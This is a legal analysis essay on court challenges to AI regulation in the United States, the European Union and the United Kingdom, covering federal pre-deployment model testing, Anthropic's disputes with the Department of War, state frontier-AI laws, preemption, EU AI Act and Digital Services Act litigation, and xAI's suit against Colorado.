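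Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* says that a mandatory version would need a statute, and that courts would quickly block one without even an arguable legal basis. *Learning Resources* makes that prediction more convincing, since the emergency law in that case at least mentioned imports.

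Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary." On June 12 the government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Americans had gone more than two weeks without either model, though some restrictions remained on access to Mythos outside the United States.

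OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 as a limited preview, saying the government had asked it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the restrictions on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. It cites an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a general release on July 8. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with rather different politics, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which describes the system as involuntary preapproval in practice.

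The sequence supports the critics but does not prove coercion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news", but he had endorsed the order, and OpenAI says it wants mandatory evaluations. A company may cooperate because it fears punishment, because it agrees with the policy, or because official approval gives it an advantage over smaller rivals.

A lawsuit would have to target a particular act, and each one has a different likely plaintiff.

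| What the government did | Who might sue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Issued Executive Order 14409 | Hardly anyone | It imposes no duty on developers |
| Asked a developer to delay a release | The developer | It must show that the request was a threat |
| Restricted access under export control law | The developer, perhaps its customers | Very limited judicial review |
| Helped choose trusted partners | A company left out | The developer also chooses, so an order against the government might not help |
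| Kept the framework secret | Anyone who has requested the records | The government may withhold classified material |

A developer that received a request could cite *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA claimed that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not threaten them to punish or suppress speech. A developer would have to show that releasing its model is speech, which no appellate court has decided. It would also need evidence of a threat, such as a message from an official that linked export controls to the developer's refusal.

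The developer could also argue that the government treats approval as compulsory, whatever it calls the system. Courts normally review only "final" agency action with legal consequences, and a request has none. But in *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a guidance document because EPA was applying it as if it were binding. The same reasoning could apply if the government routinely punished developers that released models without approval.

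Export controls are harder to challenge because Congress did authorize them. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. If the June directive relied on that act, Anthropic could not have challenged its reasons as arbitrary. It could have argued that the directive was unconstitutional or that the officials had acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside their powers. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described an *ultra vires* claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". If Anthropic sued now, it would also have to explain why the dispute still matters after the government lifted most of the restrictions.

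Secrecy makes all these claims harder to prepare. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A watchdog group has sued in Washington for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). The suit could produce evidence for other challengers but would not end the testing.

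A secret threshold would be a serious weakness if the government ever made the system mandatory, because developers can't comply with a threshold they don't know. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them. That would reduce the problem with little harm to security.

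### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has tested how far courts will restrain pressure on an AI company. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without those restrictions. Three days later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

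The department relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, though it lost its *ultra vires* claim. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process, and that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary and capricious. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

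On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malicious intent under this act. The possibility that Claude might refuse to work during a military operation was enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act does require malice.

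The two courts also disagreed about the motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and its designation, which the court attributed to the failed negotiations. That explanation is plausible for a decision about what the department buys, since Hegseth had set a deadline for a contract term. It is much less plausible for one of the actions before the California court, a ban on contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic.

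On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

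The disagreement also matters for the testing arrangement, because a developer that declined to submit a model could lose government business. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, the government would not have to show that the company meant harm, but it would need a security reason connected with what it buys. Refusing to join a voluntary program is not obviously such a reason.

### State laws and models trained elsewhere

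A company might train a model in Texas, run it on computers in Virginia and sell access to it in California. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from this a limit on how far states may interfere with that commerce, even where Congress has done nothing. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly bars states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state competitors. If California exempted companies based in San Francisco from SB 53, a court would almost certainly strike down the exemption.

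None of the three frontier laws discriminates against out-of-state companies, so challengers would have to challenge the laws' effects on business in other states. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would bear most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

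The pork producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats all states alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a melon grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant across the border in California. The order was mainly meant to improve the reputation of Arizona's fruit, and the Court ruled for the grower.

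In *Ross* the producers lost this claim 5–4, but the majority disagreed on why. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' concern for animals. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The four dissenters would have let the case go on, and two members of the majority also wanted to keep the *Pike* test. That weighing test therefore survives, with the support of at least six justices at the time. But a challenger must first show a substantial burden on commerce itself, and higher costs for some companies may not be enough.

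The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act fail *Pike* because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, answers that this is a policy judgment and that New York's legislature made a different one. He also points out that the Court in *Pike* distinguished the melon rule from safety laws. His conclusion is sound for the current laws. Where their incident-reporting deadlines differ, for example, a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest.

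The burden would be greater if states imposed conflicting requirements. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck had to change its mudguards to drive lawfully through both states. The Court struck down the Illinois rule. A developer normally trains one model for the whole country, so it would have a similar complaint if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited.

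A state takes a greater risk when it regulates what happens inside a company in another state. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit struck down parts of an Indiana law on vaping liquids that controlled how factories in other states were run, including their sinks and their contracts with security firms. The court explained that Indiana could set standards for the liquid sold there but could not manage the factories. A developer in San Francisco could cite this case against Illinois's audit duty, because the auditor checks internal controls at the developer's California offices.

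Illinois could answer that it lets developers design their own controls, and that *Ross*, in which Iowa farmers also had to rebuild their barns to sell pork in California, has weakened the reasoning in *Legato Vapors*. That answer would probably succeed for a model that people in Illinois use. It would be weaker for a model that a company uses only internally in Texas and offers to nobody in the state that requires the report. California's requirement to summarize internal-use risks could raise this problem. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that California could not require royalties on art sales that took place entirely in other states. A court could avoid the conflict by reading SB 53 to cover only companies or models with a real connection to California.

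### Can the president or an agency displace state law?

Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when Congress says so expressly, when Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. Preemption requires a valid federal law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the enforcement priorities and preferences of federal officials do not preempt state law.

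Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, does not by itself preempt any state law. It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard. A leaked draft had criticized SB 53 by name, but the signed version did not. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step under the order.

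Bullock thinks the threat to federal grants could affect states most. Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with onerous AI laws. Bullock puts the total pool at more than $21 billion. Small rural states may need that money, while California and New York can more easily do without it. A state that lost funds could argue that Congress, not the president, decides what conditions to attach to a grant.

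Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comments on a policy statement. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's original AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

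EPIC is right about the statement itself, because a policy statement only tells the public how an agency reads the law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of a drug's label preempted state injury suits. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no deference and upheld a Vermont jury's award to a musician who lost her arm after an injection. After *Loper Bright*, a judge has even less reason to accept an agency's opinion on a legal question. The FTC could override a state law only if a federal statute or a valid federal rule actually conflicted with it. The theory also has little to do with the frontier laws, since a company can publish a safety framework without deceiving anyone.

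If the FTC or the FCC instead wrote a binding rule, it would face the same tests as an agency seeking stricter regulation. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not bar states from adopting their own internet rules in an area where it had given up its power to regulate. An FCC rule on AI disclosures would raise that problem, because Congress gave the commission authority over communications, not over language models.

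Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in January 2026. In a memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, she planned suits claiming that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal. The best-known result so far is the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's suit over Colorado's discrimination law, an intervention Pillsbury links to the order. The department relied there on equal protection, not on either of the grounds Trump had emphasized. Bullock had predicted that the task force would find few good targets, since few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with, and a company harmed by such a law could sue without the government's help.

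Congress could settle the matter by statute. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. How much of the three laws would survive depends partly on whether "new" includes obligations that states adopted before the federal act. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set terms for their own purchases.

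Trahan is now rewriting the bill. Her outline of November 19 proposes "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws that protect the public less than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies that use AI systems to help build new models. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, when any bill that the old Congress has not passed must start again. Trump could veto the bill if Congress passes it.

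Courts would then have to decide which state laws are more protective. If the federal act required incident reports within seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly stand and California's 15-day deadline would not. Comparing audits would be harder. Illinois requires an audit every year, while a federal law might require one only every two years but have it examine the model as well as the company's paperwork. A judge could reasonably call either more protective, so Congress would be wise to make the comparison provision by provision or to name an official who decides.

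## How do courts in the European Union and the United Kingdom review such rules?

Judges in the European Union can consider whether an AI law burdens developers more than its benefits justify, which American judges stopped doing for ordinary business regulation in 1937. The EU courts seldom overturn economic legislation on that ground. British judges can apply a similar test, but they cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

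### What the AI Act requires above 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act is a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member state. Its heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, as of July 2026, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' compute threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

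DeepSeek-V3 was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, but the Commission could still designate it using other criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists these criteria, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset. The American state laws have no similar way to cover a capable model that needed little compute.

Developers can also contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The developer may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), these arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects them, the model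 remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

The developer of such a model has a real duty to evaluate it, which no American frontier law imposes. It must test the model with standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at the EU level.

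Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A developer also risks a fine if it refuses to let the Commission evaluate its model.

The Commission has had these powers only since August 2, 2026. On August 29, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, incidents at AI labs became a further test, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. No developer appears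 to have brought a case about the general-purpose model duties to the EU courts yet.

### How a developer gets before the judges

It is too late to ask the EU courts to annul the AI Act itself. Challengers have two months from publication to file, plus about three and a half weeks under the courts' procedural rules. The EU published the act on July 12, 2024, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, so the deadline passed in early October 2024.

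A developer would probably have failed even if it had sued in time. A company can challenge EU legislation directly only if the legislation concerns it individually. Under *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), the legislation must affect the company because of something that sets it apart from everyone else. A rule that applies to anyone who trains a large enough model does not single out a company in this way.

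The developer can instead challenge a decision that the Commission addresses to it, such as a designation or a refusal to accept its arguments under Article 52. It must file within two months and ten days of receiving the decision. The case goes to the General Court in Luxembourg, and the loser can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

In the same case, the developer can argue that the decision is unlawful because the regulation it is based on is invalid. This argument, called a plea of illegality, has no deadline of its own. If it succeeds, the court annuls the decision and refuses to apply the provision in that case, but the regulation remains in force.

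An AI developer may have to prompt the Commission to make a decision before it can use this route. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls under the AI Act automatically, so a developer that only notifies the Commission may have nothing to challenge until the Commission makes a demand or imposes a fine. If it also submits evidence that its model is harmless and the Commission rejects that evidence, the developer can challenge the rejection in court.

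A national court can also ask the Court of Justice whether an EU law is valid. It must do so before refusing to apply the law, because under *Foto-Frost* (1987) only the EU courts may declare EU law invalid. This route matters less for AI developers, since the Commission rather than national authorities enforces the duties on general-purpose models. The question could still arise in a private lawsuit, for example if a European customer refused to pay for a model that broke the act. But a developer that clearly could have challenged a Commission decision in time cannot challenge it later in a national court.

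Fines get the fullest review. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101, replacing the Commission's figure with its own. A company that challenges a fine therefore risks a larger one. The chemical company BASF challenged a cartel fine of €34.97 million, and in 2007 the court raised it to €35.024 million.

### When is a law "manifestly inappropriate"?

The principle of proportionality requires an EU law to be suitable for its aim, to go no further than necessary and not to impose excessive burdens. But when a law involves complex political, economic or technical choices, the EU's Court of Justice overturns it only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". Two cases that British courts referred to the Court before Brexit show how much discretion this test leaves to the legislature.

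In *Vodafone* (2010), phone companies challenged EU caps on the price of calls made abroad, arguing that capping wholesale prices would have been enough without capping retail prices too. The Court of Justice upheld both caps. The average retail charge had been €1.15 a minute, more than five times the cost of providing the wholesale service, and the Commission had studied the alternatives. The Court added that protecting consumers can justify even substantial losses for some businesses.

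*Afton Chemical* (2010) is a closer analogy to AI regulation because the science was uncertain. Afton made MMT, a fuel additive containing manganese. The EU limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per liter of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, while research into its health effects continued. Afton argued that nobody had shown the additive was harmful at normal doses. The Court rejected this argument under the precautionary principle, which allows a legislature to restrict a product when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely if the risk materializes. A court would probably also reject an AI developer's argument that catastrophic risk is speculative.

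The Court also said in *Afton* that the EU institutions must be able to show that they considered the relevant facts. Under rational basis review, by contrast, a judge can uphold a law for a reason that no legislator had in mind. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court annulled a reform of cotton subsidies because the EU had left out certain labor costs when it estimated whether farmers could still make a profit.

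A developer might look for a similar gap in the evidence behind the 10^25 threshold, but the gap would have to be serious. In *Amazon v Commission* (2025), one of two recent judgments about a different numerical threshold, the General Court of the European Union said that the legislature does not always need an impact assessment and that underestimating companies' costs does not by itself make a law disproportionate.

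### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, puts extra duties on any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These "very large" platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, pay for independent audits, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to data. These duties closely resemble those in the American frontier laws.

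The German fashion retailer Zalando was the first company to challenge the act, according to RTÉ. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part counts as an online platform. Zalando said about 30 million people used that part, but the Commission counted all 83 million visitors. In September 2025 the General Court sided with the Commission because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen outside sellers' products, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025). The judges also rejected Zalando's claims about legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

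An AI developer could face the same difficulty. If it claims that some of its computing went into failed experiments rather than the finished model, it will need records that separate the two.

Amazon challenged the user threshold itself and did not dispute its user numbers. It sued in July 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued General Court interim ruling in Amazon lawsuit against European Commission*. It relied on five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and lost on every point in November 2025.

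| Charter right | What Amazon objected to | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to conduct a business | The cost and complexity of the extra duties | An interference, but not manifestly inappropriate |
| Property | The same duties | Administrative burdens that left Amazon the owner of its platform |
| Equal treatment | Being treated like a social network, and unlike retailers and smaller marketplaces | A line that was neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate |
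| Expression | Having to offer recommendations that do not use customers' personal profiles | An interference, justified by consumer protection |
| Private life, which covers confidential business information | The advertising archive and researchers' access to data | An interference, but a proportionate one |

The EU Charter expressly protects the freedom to conduct a business, whereas American courts abandoned their closest equivalent along with *Lochner*. This protection did little to help Amazon. The court said that the existence of a milder alternative could not prove a violation, because the legislature only had to avoid a manifestly inappropriate choice. Amazon argued that small marketplaces sell more dangerous goods than large ones, but the court replied that a dangerous product on a large marketplace can reach far more people.

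The court gave confidential information stronger protection by asking whether other means could achieve the aim equally well with less intrusion. That test is closer to the American tests for speech than to rational basis review. Amazon suggested showing the advertising archive only to researchers and officials. The court answered that consumers, journalists and consumer groups would then learn less. It also noted that advertising brought in only 7 percent of Amazon's revenue, and that platforms could ask to change a researcher's request to protect trade secrets.

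Amazon's evidence was weak. The company gave no estimate of the cost of changing its computer systems, and its economic study relied partly on research from 1953. xAI's claim about training data in California had a similar weakness, and companies have lost for this reason in Europe before. In *PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court of Justice let the agency release a drug maker's clinical study report, with some redactions, because the company had not explained specifically how the release would harm it. An AI developer would at least start from a better position than Amazon on publicity, because much of the safety information the AI Act requires goes to the Commission, not to the public.

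Amazon's speech claim covered only the rule on recommendations, so it was much narrower than a company's claim would have been in the United States. Amazon did not argue that the mandatory risk assessments compelled it to express opinions, the argument that succeeded in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. That argument would be harder to win in Europe, where courts give governments considerable room to regulate commercial expression.

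Zalando said it would appeal (Law Society Gazette, *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*), and Amazon said it intended to (AFP, *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025). The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on either case.

### Would the compute threshold survive?

The AI Act's threshold is easier to defend than the Digital Services Act's 45-million-user threshold in one respect, because developers can rebut the AI Act's presumption. They therefore could not repeat Amazon's complaint that the Digital Services Act did not let a platform rebut the assumption that its size made it risky.

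The AI Act's threshold is weaker in another respect. A platform's user count directly measures how many people it could expose to harm, while training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the act's introductory text, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk. A developer challenging the threshold could quote those words along with the research on distillation and inference.

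A challenge to the number alone would probably still lose. The same recital describes the figure as an initial one, to be adjusted over time, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary. The judges in *Amazon* also accepted that case-by-case criteria would have been slower and more expensive to apply, and the same is true of AI models. The outcome would therefore be much the same as under *FCC v. Beach Communications*, though the EU would have to defend its actual reasoning.

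The developer would do better to argue that its own model is safe. Suppose it trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and the model shows little ability on every test of dangerous capabilities, but the Commission rejects the results the developer submits. The closest precedent is *ByteDance v Commission* (2024), which concerned the Digital Markets Act. That Act presumes that a platform above certain sizes is a "gatekeeper", and its wording on how a platform can rebut the presumption is nearly the same as the AI Act's. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms, but the General Court agreed with the Commission that ByteDance's evidence was not good enough.

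ByteDance had to "manifestly" cast doubt on the presumption, and Article 52 does not use that word. Test results about one model are also more concrete than arguments about a company's market position. A court would be reluctant to redo the Commission's technical assessment, but it could annul a decision that ignored relevant results or got the facts wrong.

### Winning on procedure

A week after *Zalando*, Meta and TikTok won a case against the Commission over the annual fee that large platforms pay for their own supervision. The fee depends partly on how many users a platform has. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the decisions setting each company's fee. The General Court held that it should have put the method in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The court annulled the decisions but kept their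 effects in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

The two companies therefore won without showing that the fee was too high or the method wrong. The AI Act lets the Commission set measurement methods in a delegated act, but the Commission has also explained how to count training compute in guidelines. If it fined a developer for crossing the 10^25 threshold under a counting rule that appeared only in the guidelines, the developer could cite the fee judgments to challenge the fine.

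Courts can also annul requests for information on procedural grounds. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for a large amount of data from a cement company because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely. The AI Office will need to explain clearly why it wants a developer's records.

The Commission's draft rules for AI Act proceedings may invite more disputes of this kind. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six investigative steps would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years, and that model developers could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. Access to the file is already an issue in two pending cases that Elon Musk and xAI's parent company brought in February 2026 against a Digital Services Act decision fining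 the social network X €120 million. They say that the Commission used evidence it had not shown them and wrongly held them responsible along with X, according to *Маск и xAI подали в суд на Еврокомиссию* (RBC, 2026), a Russian news report. The cases don't concern the AI Act, but a ruling on access to evidence could affect how the Commission investigates AI developers.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has not enacted an equivalent of the AI Act. If Parliament passed one, the courts could not strike it down, because Parliament is sovereign and judges must apply its Acts. In *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974), a landowner claimed that the railway had misled Parliament into passing an Act that cost him his rights to some land. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to investigate the claim. British courts could set aside Acts that conflicted with EU law while the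 country was a member, but Brexit ended that power for new legislation.

The Human Rights Act 1998 gives judges two milder powers. They must interpret legislation to fit the European Convention on Human Rights as far as possible. If they can't, a higher court may issue a declaration of incompatibility, a formal statement that the legislation violates a Convention right. Companies can rely on the Convention's rights to free expression and property, but the Convention contains no general right to run a business.

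A declaration leaves the law in force. If Parliament required developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model, and a court declared that this violated free expression, developers would still have to pass it. Ministers can use a fast procedure to amend the law, but they don't have to. In *A v Home Secretary* (2004), the House of Lords declared that the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects was incompatible with the Convention, and Parliament replaced the law in March 2005. But after a Scottish court issued a declaration in 2007 against the ban on prisoners voting, Parliament kept the ban for UK general elections.

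Courts have more power over secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers an Act gives them. A court can quash these rules if the minister exceeded those powers, acted irrationally, followed an unfair procedure or violated a Convention right. A British AI law might well let ministers set its compute threshold through such rules, so that they could update it without a new Act.

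The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, has challenged the thresholds set under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. Regulations put the strictest duties on websites that use an algorithm to recommend content and have more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also share other people's posts. Wikimedia argued that these criteria could cover Wikipedia, although the government meant to target social media. The High Court upheld the regulations in August 2025, but the judge warned that his ruling did not permit the government to impose duties that would seriously hamper Wikipedia, and he left room for a later challenge. A developer whose harmless model exceeded a British compute threshold could expect a similar response.

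Ministers sometimes lose these cases. In 2014 the UK government let people make copies, for their own use, of music they had bought. It provided no compensation for musicians because it believed the harm to them would be minimal. The High Court found in 2015 that the evidence did not support that belief and quashed the rule. The standard the court applied came partly from EU copyright law, so the case is an imperfect guide to what a court would demand now.

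In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Supreme Court quashed an order that barred British financial firms from dealing with one Iranian bank over Iran's nuclear program, even though Parliament had approved it. The Treasury had not explained why it singled out that bank when others posed the same risk, and it had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand. An order aimed at a single AI developer could be challenged on both grounds.

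British judges can therefore demand better reasons for a threshold set by a minister than American judges would demand for one set by a legislature. A threshold in the Act itself would be safer from British courts than any American statute is from American courts, but ministers could change it without Parliament only if the Act gave them that power.

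## What can a lawsuit change before any final ruling?

None of xAI's three suits against state AI laws appears to have reached a final judgment, but Colorado has already repealed the law that xAI challenged there. Companies don't have to comply with a requirement while a court has suspended it, and a legislature may rewrite a law before a court rules on its validity. But challengers often fail to win a suspension, and a suspension may cover only part of the law or only some companies.

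### Colorado replaces its law

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before SB24-205, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, was due to take effect. It argued, among other things, that the law would compel it to speak. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* describes as the Trump administration's first move in court against state AI regulation. Within days, all sides asked the court to put the case on hold because the legislature might soon replace the law.

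On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. Weiser promised not to enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI agreed to file that request within 28 days after Colorado adopted final rules for the law or its replacement. No judge had considered whether xAI's claims had merit.

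Lawmakers introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. They passed it 57–6 and 34–1, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements they dropped, including the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, annual impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. From January 1, 2027, the main duties of companies that use automated tools in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters will be to tell people they use them and to explain unfavorable decisions within 30 days. Companies must also let people correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, request human review of the decision.

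Colorado was already rewriting its AI law when xAI sued, so the suit may not explain why the governor signed the new statute five weeks later. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature postponed it in 2025. Bloomberg Government reports that a working group he convened that autumn released its own rewrite in March, before xAI sued. Weiser had also pressed for the postponement, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), and xAI quoted his concerns in its complaint against him. The software company Palantir had moved its headquarters from Colorado to Florida after naming the AI law as a concern in its annual reports. The law firm Taft, in *Colorado Act Legislation*, attributes the new statute to several years of negotiation.

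The suits may still have made a deal easier. Legislators had failed to agree on substantive changes in 2025, and the prospect of defending the old law against the federal government gave its supporters a reason to compromise. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) gives federal pressure part of the credit. Some of that pressure came before the suit, since Trump's executive order of December 2025 had singled out Colorado's law. But the agreement to pause enforcement made a deal less urgent, because companies would not have faced penalties on June 30 even without one. The suits probably sped up a rewrite that was coming anyway, but there is little sign that they determined its content. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, the rewrite followed the working group's recommendations.

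The suit had a clearer effect on enforcement, because the agreement also covers the replacement law. If Colorado adopted its final rules on December 31, xAI would have until January 28 to request an injunction. If the judge then took three months to rule, the attorney general could not start enforcing the new law until May 12, more than four months after it took effect.

An attorney general can therefore suspend a law in practice without any judge finding fault with it. Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that Colorado officials had once again delayed protecting their constituents. The pause changed little in this case, since Weiser had not planned to enforce the law until the rules were finished. xAI may also never get a ruling on its claim that designing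 a model is speech. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the rewrite removed many of the provisions xAI attacked, which could make some or all of its claims moot, leaving nothing in them for the court to decide.

### A year without climate-risk reports

A court suspended California's SB 261 even though the state defended it. The law required large companies to publish their first reports on financial risks from climate change by January 1, 2026. Business groups asked a trial judge to block it and lost. The Ninth Circuit scheduled their appeal for argument in January, after the deadline, so on November 10, 2025, they asked the Supreme Court for emergency relief.

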